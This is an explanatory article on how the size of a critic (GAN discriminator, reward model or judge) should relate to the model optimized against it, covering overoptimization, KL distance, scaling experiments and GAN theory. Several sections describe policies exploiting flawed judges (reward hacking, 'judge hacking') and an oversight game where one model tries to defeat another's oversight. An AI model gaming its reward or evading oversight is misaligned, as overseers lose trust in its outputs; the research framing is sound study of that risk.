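# Critic size relative to the optimized model in GANs and in reward model scaling studies

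## How one model is trained on another model's score

Several machine learning methods train one neural network to raise the score that a second network gives its outputs. The second network is called the critic, and the first is the optimized model. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images and other data, work this way, as does reinforcement learning from feedback, which developers use to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. In a GAN, the critic is a discriminator, a network that tells real images from generated ones. For a language model, the critic is either a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons between responses, or a judge, a language model that grades responses.

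These critics only approximate the quality that developers care about, and each makes mistakes. Training moves the optimized model towards whatever scores well, including outputs that the critic overrates. A bigger critic, meaning one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), tends to make fewer mistakes but takes more compute to train and run.

### The generator and the discriminator

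*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the GAN. The optimized model in a GAN is the generator, a function G that turns a list of random numbers z into a sample. *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (Ruthotto and Haber, 2021) describes a small generator for handwritten digits. It takes two random numbers, passes them through three layers with a total of 42,913 trainable weights, and outputs the 784 grey values of a 28×28-pixel image.

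The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. One formula states the aims of both networks:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first E is an average over real images and the second is over random inputs. Training adjusts the discriminator to make V large, which requires D(x) near 1 for real images and D(G(z)) near 0 for generated ones. It adjusts the generator to make V small. Since G appears only in the second term, the generator can lower V only by pushing D(G(z)) towards 1. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks could represent any function, the game between them would have a single solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, D outputs 1/2 everywhere, and V equals −log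 4, about −1.39. The proof assumes unlimited capacity, so it doesn't show how large either network should be.

In practice the two networks take turns. The algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, then moves the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V. After k such steps, it draws new random numbers and moves the generator's parameters one step in the direction that lowers V. To find that direction, it uses the derivative of D to calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, then applies the chain rule to calculate the effect of changing the generator's weights. The generator therefore receives information about real images only through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues set k = 1, which requires the least computation. Two years later Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, still favoured one step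 each, though he noted that many authors recommended more steps for one network than for the other.

Most implementations train the generator to maximize log D(G(z)), as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, instead of minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator gives nearly every generated image a score close to 0, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat, so minimizing it changes the generator very little at each step. Both objectives push the score up, but for an image that scores 0.01, the gradient of log D(G(z)) is 99 times as large.

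Suppose a digit generator starts by producing grey smears, which the discriminator scores around 0.02. Over training, the background turns black and the strokes turn white with clean edges. At some point the generator outputs a crisp, curved shape that scores 0.9 but isn't a digit, although it has the texture of handwriting. The discriminator at that point responds to edges and contrast but not to overall shape. In a GAN the high score doesn't last, because the next discriminator step includes such images among the fakes and their score drops.

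### Reward models and judges

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and hence a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning such a model goes by the name of policy. No formula separates a good summary from a bad one, so developers begin with human opinions. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave paid labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better; the dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the answers. It was itself a language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

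loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) converts a difference in score into a probability. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first summary, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Only differences enter the loss, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues placed it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

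Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to general requests to produce InstructGPT. Their labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. To test whether the reward models could predict other people's preferences, they split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, close to the rate of about 73% at which the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another.

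Developers can use a language model as a judge without training it on comparison data, although they can train it further for grading. They give it the question, the response and perhaps a marking scheme or reference answer, and ask for a verdict. A short program turns the verdict into a reward, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling is one of two ways to optimize against either critic. It draws n responses from the policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

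Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. Because a response consists of discrete tokens, the gradient of the score cannot pass back into the policy as it passes from a discriminator into an image generator. The algorithm therefore uses only the scores, making high-scoring responses more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO, which raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. It also removes the incentive to change any of these probabilities by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

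PPO usually uses an additional value network to estimate the expected score, while GRPO does not. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), like much of the reinforcement learning literature, calls this network the "critic". It is not a critic in the sense of the scoring model, because it predicts the score rather than assigning it.

A policy in training might be asked how a shirt's final price compares with the original after rising by 20% and then falling by 20%. The final price is 4% lower, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The policy produces four responses. The first argues in well-ordered steps that the two changes are equal and opposite, so the price returns to the original. The second says "4% less" with no working, and the other two are unfinished. The judge accepts only the first, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Best-of-4 sampling returns the wrong answer. Under GRPO, the group mean is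 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update then makes the wrong answer more probable and the correct answer less probable.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The judge's verdict in this example is the proxy reward, the score that training raises. The gold reward is a separate score or label that stands for true quality. Here an answer key would supply it, giving 0 to the fluent response and 1 to "4% less". The unreadable digit also has both scores, a high proxy score from the discriminator and a low gold score from anyone who tries to read it.

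One such mistake shows that the critic is imperfect, but it doesn't establish overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overoptimization as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and names both discriminators and reward models as learned proxies to which the law applies. Its wording covers static proxies, which reward models usually are but discriminators are not, because they are retrained throughout. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The "gold" reward therefore measures agreement with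 a larger model, which makes the gap between the two rewards cheap to measure but doesn't establish how closely either one follows human opinion.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but the reward itself is flawed. His examples are long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output.

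### KL distance

Comparing one run with another requires a measure of how far optimization has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from its starting point π₀:

KL = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

with the average taken over responses y that the trained policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree. If training has made each response that the policy now gives 20 times as probable as before, the KL distance is log 20, or about 3 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping π and π₀ changes the result, so "distance" is a loose term.

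Developers also use this quantity as a penalty during training. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from each reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They did this partly to keep the policy from producing summaries too different from those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for such summaries. Ouyang and colleagues added a similar penalty to reduce overoptimization.

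For best-of-n sampling a formula gives the KL distance from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by score. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's output that scores no higher than a given response. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of such a response. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n), or log n − (n − 1)/n.

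With n = 1,000 the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n up to both values. The distance grows with the logarithm of n, so sixty times as many samples added only about four nats.

Researchers generally treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, however large n is, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which can be true of paragraph-length answers but not of a policy that replies only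 "yes" or "no".

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with PPO requires a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so ten nats represents a different amount of optimization under each method. They advise against using KL distance to compare the two.

### The question of relative size

None of these definitions fixes the size of the critic, and early practice varied widely. Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, because this saved computation and because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Their reward model was 4.6 times as large as the smallest policy and about a thirtieth of the size of the largest. For GANs, the common teaching, repeated in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), is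 that the generator and discriminator must improve together. That advice concerns skill, and turning it into a parameter count would require further evidence.

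## What a capacity ratio measures and what would make it stable

The size ratio is the critic's parameter count divided by the optimized model's, which is easy to calculate when both counts are public. Other measures of capacity can rank the two models in the opposite order. Even when two researchers agree on a measure, one may be looking for the critic size that works best and the other for the smallest size that works at all.

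### Measures of relative capacity

A network's total parameter count includes every weight, while its active parameter count includes only the weights used to process a single token. The two counts differ in a mixture-of-experts model, where some layers consist of many parallel subnetworks and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters but only 37 billion active ones. If it were the critic for a 70-billion-parameter policy in which every weight is active, it would be nearly ten times as large as the policy by total parameters and about half as large by active parameters.

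Neither count reflects how long a judge reasons before giving its verdict. A model with P active parameters performs roughly 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token of output. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to compare the compute needed to solve maths problems with the compute needed to check the answers. A model wrote S solutions to each problem, and the same model or a fine-tuned copy wrote V verifications of each solution, which were written checks ending in "yes" or "no". If a verification is λ times as long as a solution, the total compute is proportional to S(1 + λV). The size ratio was always 1, but with λ = 2, one verification took twice as much compute as the solution it checked, and 32 verifications took 64 times as much.

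For a critic that trains alongside the optimized model, the number of updates matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues' update ratio, k, is the number of discriminator steps per generator step. A frozen critic isn't updated while the optimized model trains, so its update ratio is zero whatever its size.

Measured skill is the hardest of these quantities to obtain, because it requires a test of both models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested judges by their AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and policies by the share of maths problems they solved. The capability gap between them is

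gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that solves 33% of the problems, the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. A gap of zero doesn't mean that the two are equally skilled, because a judge can get an AUC of 0.5 by guessing, while a policy that guesses solves almost nothing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) put both roles on one scale by making models compete. One model, the Guard, tries to maintain oversight while another, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. They used the win rates of every Guard against every Houdini to give each model two chess-style Elo ratings, one for each role. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning ten games out of eleven.

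A larger critic doesn't always judge better. On answers from the same policy, Wang measured an AUC of 0.844 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and 0.829 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Training can also improve a critic without enlarging it. Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier fine-tuned for checking matched an untuned one's performance with up to 16 times less compute.

The table below describes an invented pair of models. The critic is a mixture-of-experts judge that reasons at length, and the optimized model is a policy in which every parameter is active.

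| Measure | Critic (invented) | Optimized model (invented) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 200 billion | 70 billion | Critic 2.9 times as large |
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 70 billion | Critic 0.29 times as large |
| Output compute per response | 4,000 tokens, 160 trillion FLOPs | 500 tokens, 70 trillion FLOPs | Critic uses 2.3 times as much |
| Updates during the run | 0 | 1,000 | Ratio of 0 |
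| Skill | AUC of 0.80 | Accuracy of 85% | Gap of −0.35 |

The critic has more total parameters and uses more compute than the optimized model, but it is lower on every other measure. If it answered only "yes" or "no" without reasoning, it would use nearly all its compute to read the 500-token response, and the compute ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 0.3.

Results from distillation suggest that skill is the most important measure. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each next token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A small teacher trained for longer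 could therefore replace a larger one with the same cross-entropy. A critic supplies a score rather than a full set of probabilities, so these results are a reason to test the same idea on critics, but they don't show that it holds for them.

### Optimum, floor and cheapest split

A critic size is an interior optimum if both smaller and larger critics give worse results. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) found such an optimum for teacher size in distillation. Students of a given size improved as the teacher grew, levelled off and then got worse. The best teacher was about 2.5 times the student's size, a rule they derived from models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They then distilled a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter teacher into students of 3 billion. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the smaller teacher's student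 scored 22.5 and the larger teacher's student scored 18.9.

Zhang and colleagues made each student by deleting weights from its teacher, though, so a student of the larger teacher had also lost more of its original network. This can't be the whole explanation, because Busbridge and colleagues didn't make their students this way and still found that a teacher could be too good for its student. In their account, the limit depends on the relative learning ability of the two models, and it becomes a fixed size ratio only when every teacher has the best balance of size and training data for its compute.

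If the requirement is instead a floor, training fails with a critic below a certain size, and a critic above that size takes more compute but never makes the result worse. Training data has a requirement like this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that overfitting in a model with N parameters depends mainly on the ratio of N^0.74 (the exponent is approximate) to the amount of data. A model 100 times as large therefore needs about 30 times as much data to avoid more overfitting, and additional data does no harm.

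The best split of a fixed compute budget can leave the critic with nothing. Singhi and colleagues compared verification with majority voting, which picks the most common answer and uses no critic. With an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths, verification needed 8 times the compute to match voting, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. At budgets where verification was worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verifications per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. The compute spent on checking relative to solving depends on the number of verifications per solution, so it also grows as the budget to the power 0.39. A tenfold budget therefore multiplies that compute ratio by about 2.5, while the size ratio stays at 1.

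The split can also depend on the policy's skill. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied how often a verifier should check a solution as a generator writes it. Strong generators could write longer correct passages between checks, which freed compute for exploring more candidates. However, checking too rarely lowered accuracy.

These questions can have different answers for the same system. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train and run the teacher, the best teacher size rose with the compute budget until it was slightly above the student's, then levelled off. Running a large teacher on all the student's training text took too much compute, and it became more efficient to train a moderately sized teacher for longer.

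### The constant-ratio claim

Let N be the size of the optimized model and M(N) the critic size it needs for a good result. A testable claim must first specify how to measure size, how both models train and what counts as good, for example that the gold reward doesn't fall within a KL distance of 10 nats. It must also specify whether M(N) is the best critic size, the smallest adequate one or the one in the cheapest split. The constant-ratio claim is then

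M(N) = r · N, with the same r for every N

The constant-ratio claim is that γ = 1 in the family M(N) = c · N^γ, where the required ratio M(N)/N equals c · N^(γ − 1).

If γ is between 0 and 1, larger policies need larger critics, but the required ratio of critic size to policy size falls. With γ = 0.5, a policy 100 times as large needs a critic 10 times as large, so the required ratio falls to a tenth. A ratio measured on small models would then overstate the critic size that a large policy needs.

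If γ = 0, one critic size is enough for every policy, so there is no required ratio. You can still divide the critic's size by the policy's, but the result changes only because the policy's size does.

The training data a model needs can grow in proportion to its size or more slowly, depending on the requirement. Kaplan and colleagues' minimum grows as model size to the power of about 0.74. The usual rule for splitting training compute most efficiently, which Busbridge and colleagues cite, is about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, or an exponent of 1. An exponent for one kind of requirement therefore can't be used for another.

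The constant-ratio claim also doesn't follow from the view that relative skill decides the outcome. Suppose a critic's skill rises by a for each unit of log M, and a policy's skill rises by b for each unit of log N. Keeping the capability gap at a fixed level requires

a · log M − b · log N = constant

and so M must grow as N^(b/a), which makes γ equal to b/a. The ratio is constant only if doubling the critic adds as much skill as doubling the policy. Wang calls the view that the gap controls how fast and how far a policy exploits its judge the gap account, and the view that the judge's own quality does so the judge account. The gap account allows any positive γ, while the judge account makes the policy's size irrelevant and implies γ = 0.

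γ may also vary with model size. Engels and colleagues modelled skill at each oversight game as rising linearly with general ability through a middle range and staying flat below and above it. If critics reach the upper flat range before policies do, making them more capable will no longer improve their play, and a ratio that worked for smaller models will stop working.

### Experiments that can test the claim

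Suppose a team trains a policy of 4 billion parameters against critics of 1, 4 and 16 billion and sees overoptimization only with the smallest. To avoid overoptimization, the critic may need about 4 billion parameters whatever the policy's size, or it may need to be about as large as the policy. Both explanations predict the same results when there is only one policy size, so testing more critics would not distinguish them.

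Keeping the critic fixed and varying the policy leaves a similar ambiguity. If larger policies do worse, the cause could be the lower ratio or the policy's own size, since a larger policy may start with better answers and have less to gain. If policy size makes no difference, γ is probably 0 over that range. In the formula above, varying the critic measures a and varying the policy measures b. A team could combine the two sets of runs to estimate γ, but only by assuming that a larger critic helps every policy equally.

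A third design enlarges both models at a constant ratio. An unchanged result would support γ = 1, provided that critic size matters at all, but a changed result would show only that a and b differ. Busbridge and colleagues avoided the same problem in fitting their scaling law by combining runs that held the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant with runs that varied it. When models are all trained at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, size and data increase together, so their effects are hard to separate.

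*A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2021) instead held the total constant, training small image GANs in which the width settings of the discriminator and generator always added up to 128. A broad range of splits around an equal one reached similarly low losses. Each network's loss got worse when nearly all the width went to the other network. Because enlarging one network shrank the other, either change could explain the worse loss. The ratio of widths also differs from the ratio of parameters, because the number of weights between two inner layers grows at least with the square of the width. A 96-to-32 split therefore gives the discriminator's inner layers at least nine times as many weights as the generator's.

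A crossed grid trains every policy size against every critic size, so it includes pairs with the same ratio but different critics, and pairs with the same critic but different ratios. In the hypothetical grid below, policies and critics each come in sizes of 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters. All three hypotheses set a minimum critic size, and for the 4-billion policy that minimum is 4 billion parameters under each of them.

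| Policy (invented) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Needs 1 billion; all three critics succeed | Needs 2 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed | Needs 4 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed |
| 4 billion | Needs 4 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed | Needs 4 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed | Needs 4 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed |
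| 16 billion | Needs 16 billion; only the 16-billion critic succeeds | Needs 8 billion; only the 16-billion critic succeeds | Needs 4 billion; critics of 4 and 16 billion succeed |

The hypotheses give the same prediction for seven of the nine pairs. They differ when both models have 1 billion parameters, where only γ = 1 predicts success, and when a 16-billion-parameter policy trains against a 4-billion-parameter critic, where only γ = 0 does. An experiment restricted to the 4-billion-parameter policy would include neither of these pairs, so it could not distinguish the hypotheses.

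This grid is too coarse to measure γ precisely, because every value between 0 and 1 produces the same successes and failures as 0.5. As the policy grows sixteenfold, the critic grows about eightfold if γ is 0.74 and sixteenfold if γ is 1. Distinguishing the two would require critic sizes less than a factor of two apart, or a graded result such as the final gold reward, with enough repeated runs to average out chance. Testing for an interior optimum also requires critics well above the expected best size. If the 16-billion policy did best with the 16-billion critic, the largest in the grid, the result would be equally consistent with an optimum and a floor.

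If a grid is built on measured skill, fitting the Elo formula to all its pairings assumes the gap account, because the formula makes the win rate depend only on the difference between two ratings. A test would have to check whether pairs with equal differences have equal win rates. The number of policies also matters. Wang crossed several judges with policies of only two sizes, and within each policy the gap is the judge's logit(AUC) minus a constant. The two accounts' predictions could therefore differ only on the contrast between those two policies, and Wang's 12 pairings were too few to separate the accounts formally.

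## What GAN theory says about discriminators that are too weak or too strong

Theorists have found problems with both very strong and very weak discriminators. A discriminator that separates real from generated images almost perfectly can leave the generator without a useful gradient. One with few parameters can fail to detect that the generator produces only a limited set of images. Where these problems begin depends on the discriminator's size, the loss and the amount of training data.

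### The optimal discriminator

For any fixed generator, a short derivation gives the best possible discriminator. Let p_data(x) be the probability density of an image x among real images and p_gen(x) its density among generated ones. The value V in the GAN formula is then the integral, over all possible images, of

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

An idealized discriminator can give one image any score without affecting the scores of others, so one can maximize this expression separately for each x. Its derivative with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)), which equals zero when

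D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

An image therefore scores 0.8 if it is four times as common among real images as among generated ones, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

Rearranging the formula gives p_data/p_gen = D*/(1 − D*), so an optimal score shows whether the generator produces an image too often or too rarely. If the generator produces a certain smudged 7 four times as often as it appears in the data, the correct score is 0.2, which pushes the generator towards other images. A poor discriminator might give the same image 0.6, which would push the generator to produce it more often.

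Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the optimal discriminator D* into the GAN objective V and obtained −log 4 + 2·JSD. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the real and generated distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture. It is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap, so lowering V against an optimal discriminator brings the generated distribution closer to the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update improves the generated distribution directly, rather than through a network's weights.

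In his tutorial, Goodfellow concluded that the discriminator can safely overpower the generator, because it estimates the ratio of the data and model densities correctly only when it is optimal. He wrote that nobody had compellingly shown that balancing the two networks was desirable or feasible. His argument implies that several discriminator steps per generator step should help, but he acknowledged that in practice they usually bring no clear improvement. The derivation of the optimal discriminator, D*, also assumes that both densities are above zero everywhere, which isn't true of images.

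### When real and generated images barely overlap

Ruthotto and Haber's digit generator has only two random inputs, so all its possible outputs lie on something like a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that the outputs of any ordinary generator network with fewer inputs than outputs likewise take up zero volume in the space of possible images. They also cite evidence that real images occupy a similarly thin region.

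The thin regions containing real and generated images hardly ever coincide. Similarly, two curves drawn on paper usually cross only at isolated points, and if they did share a segment, a tiny random shift would separate them. Except at such crossings, a perfect discriminator can give 1 to every real image and 0 to every generated one. Its score is then constant in a small neighbourhood around almost every image, so the generator gets no direction in which to improve.

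Arjovsky and Bottou also showed how the gradient shrinks as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. If its scores and slopes together differ from the perfect discriminator's by less than ε, the gradient of the generator's original loss is smaller than

M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M measures how strongly the generator's images respond to changes in its weights. The limit is M when ε is 0.5 and about a hundredth of M when ε is 0.01.

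To test this, they trained a DCGAN, a standard GAN built from convolutional layers, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good. The generator's gradient shrank quickly, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator steps. The size ratio could not have predicted this problem, because the discriminator became too strong through training alone, without gaining any parameters.

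### How the loss affects what counts as too strong

Suppose every real data point is 0 and the generator always outputs a single number θ. A perfect discriminator scores the real data 1 and θ 0, whether θ is 5 or 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 in both cases, even though 0.01 is much closer to the real data.

The usual alternative is the non-saturating loss, in which the generator maximizes log D(G(z)). Its gradient is the slope of the discriminator's score divided by the score, which keeps it from vanishing but can make it erratic. Near a perfect discriminator, both numbers are tiny, so a small error in either can change the quotient greatly. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the gradient would have infinite variance if these errors were independent random noise. They acknowledged that this assumption is too strong, so they also measured the gradients in their DCGANs. As the discriminator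 trained, the gradients grew larger and noisier, and updating the generator with them made the images noticeably worse. The exception was a DCGAN that had already converged.

Goodfellow advised changing the training objective rather than weakening the discriminator. He recommended the non-saturating loss for vanishing gradients and one-sided label smoothing for very large gradients. One-sided label smoothing trains the discriminator to output about 0.9 instead of 1 for real images. The optimal score then becomes 0.9 · p_data/(p_data + p_gen), and training pushes the discriminator less toward extreme scores.

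Another remedy replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. An equivalent definition is

W = max over f of E[f(real)] − E[f(generated)]

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The discriminator takes the place of f and outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. In the example with 0 and θ, the distance is simply the size of θ. The best f is a straight line between the two points, so the generator receives a gradient of size 1 however far it is from the target. Training the discriminator for longer then makes the gradient more accurate instead of smaller.

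This works only if something limits the discriminator's slope. Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) name three methods in *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*. Weight clipping confines every weight to a fixed range. A gradient penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the slope departs from its target, usually 1. Spectral normalization rescales each layer to limit how far it can stretch its input. A discriminator that is too strong for the original loss can therefore be safe under a Wasserstein loss with the same number of parameters.

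### What a small discriminator cannot detect

A Wasserstein loss doesn't help when the discriminator is too small, because a network with limited parameters can't represent every function allowed by the definition of Wasserstein distance. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, therefore studied the distance that a GAN actually minimizes, which they call the neural net distance. In the Wasserstein case, it is the largest difference between the average scores of real and generated images that any discriminator in a given family can achieve.

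They proved that this distance can be almost zero even if the generator produces relatively few distinct images. Let the discriminators have p parameters, confined to a fixed range, and scores between 0 and 1. A generator that outputs only m different images can then bring the distance down to ε if

m ≥ c · p · log(L·p/ε) / ε²

Here c is a universal constant and L measures how quickly scores can change with the parameters. Other losses add factors for their range and steepness.

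The proof shows that a random sample of m real images is good enough if the generator outputs each of them with probability 1/m.

1. Take a single discriminator. Its average score on the m images estimates its average on all real images, much as a poll estimates the opinion of a country. The probability of an error of ε/4 or more falls exponentially as ε²m rises.
2. The family contains infinitely many discriminators, but those with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores. A finite grid can therefore represent them all. The grid has p dimensions, and the logarithm of its number of points is about p · log(L·p/ε).
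3. The probability that any discriminator on the grid makes such an error is at most the number of grid points multiplied by the probability for one of them. This product is negligible once ε²m is larger than a constant times p · log(L·p/ε), which is the condition stated above.
4. Every other discriminator has a neighbour on the grid, and moving to that neighbour changes each of its two averages by at most ε/8. Its error is therefore at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8, or ε/2, which is within the permitted ε.

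Doubling the discriminator's parameters slightly more than doubles the number of images that the formula requires. Halving ε roughly quadruples it.

The result holds even if the discriminator learns from far more than m real images, because its number of parameters limits it. The generator also needn't copy the training set, since its m images can be realistic ones that aren't in that set.

The minimum number of parameters a discriminator needs to rule out generators that produce only m images doesn't depend on the generator's size. In terms of the family M(N) = c · N^γ, a fixed target for diversity therefore gives γ = 0. A developer who expects larger generators to cover more images would need larger discriminators too, but that expectation, not the theorem, would determine how fast discriminator size grows with generator size. A discriminator that exceeds the minimum may still fail to produce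 a diverse generator.

Arora and colleagues proved a separate result about the generator's size, which doesn't give a constant ratio either. They combined many small generators, each producing nearly the same image every time, into one network that picks a generator at random. To fool every discriminator with p parameters, this construction uses roughly p/ε² generators, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each generator has about p parameters, so the whole network has about p²/ε². A discriminator ten times as large would therefore call for a generator about a hundred times as large. This size is sufficient, but a much smaller generator might also work.

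### Counting the distinct images a GAN produces

The bound shows that a generator with low diversity can fool the discriminator, but not that training produces such a generator. That generator could still produce many different images. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, before including the constant and the logarithm.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used a test based on the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a generator produces. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Similarly, if a random batch of s generated images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator produces roughly s² distinct images. The estimate is good only to within a small factor, since the same rule gives 529 days in a year instead of 365. Generated images are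 almost never identical in every pixel, so a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch and the researchers checked them for near-duplicates.

They applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces was enough to find duplicates, which implies that the generator produces about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. The duplicated faces were not copies of training photographs. The test can underestimate the variety of a generator that produces one face very often and a huge number of others rarely, though such uneven output is itself a fault.

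Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with eight discriminator widths from 16 to 128 and kept the other settings fixed. Width is the number of filters in the first layer, and the later layers scale with it. Because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, the largest discriminator had about 64 times as many as the smallest. The diversity of the generated images grew almost in proportion to the number of discriminator parameters and then levelled off. Arora and Zhang suggested that extra width may stop adding useful capacity unless other settings, such as depth, also change.

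They called this a crude first test. The result agrees with the theorem, but the generator stayed fixed, so the ratio of discriminator to generator size also rose about 64-fold, which could equally explain the growth in diversity. The plateau is also ambiguous, because the generator may have reached its own limit.

They also found that discriminator size isn't the only influence on how many distinct faces a GAN produces. They tested adversarially learned inference (ALI), a GAN variant that also learns to map images back to the random inputs. Its discriminator was roughly the same size as the DCGAN's, but a batch had to contain 1,000 faces to have an even chance of including a duplicate. That implies about a million distinct faces, six times as many as the DCGAN produced.

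Low diversity can also come from the way the two networks take turns. Goodfellow pointed out that if the generator optimizes fully against the current discriminator, its best response is to turn every random input into the single highest-scoring image. Arora and colleagues constructed an example with three real points spaced evenly around a circle and a generator that could place three points anywhere on it. If the generator's points started together and each network in turn made its best response to the other, the points stayed together and jumped from one real point to another. A larger generator would not have fixed this, because this one could already match the data exactly.

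### Discriminators that memorize their training images

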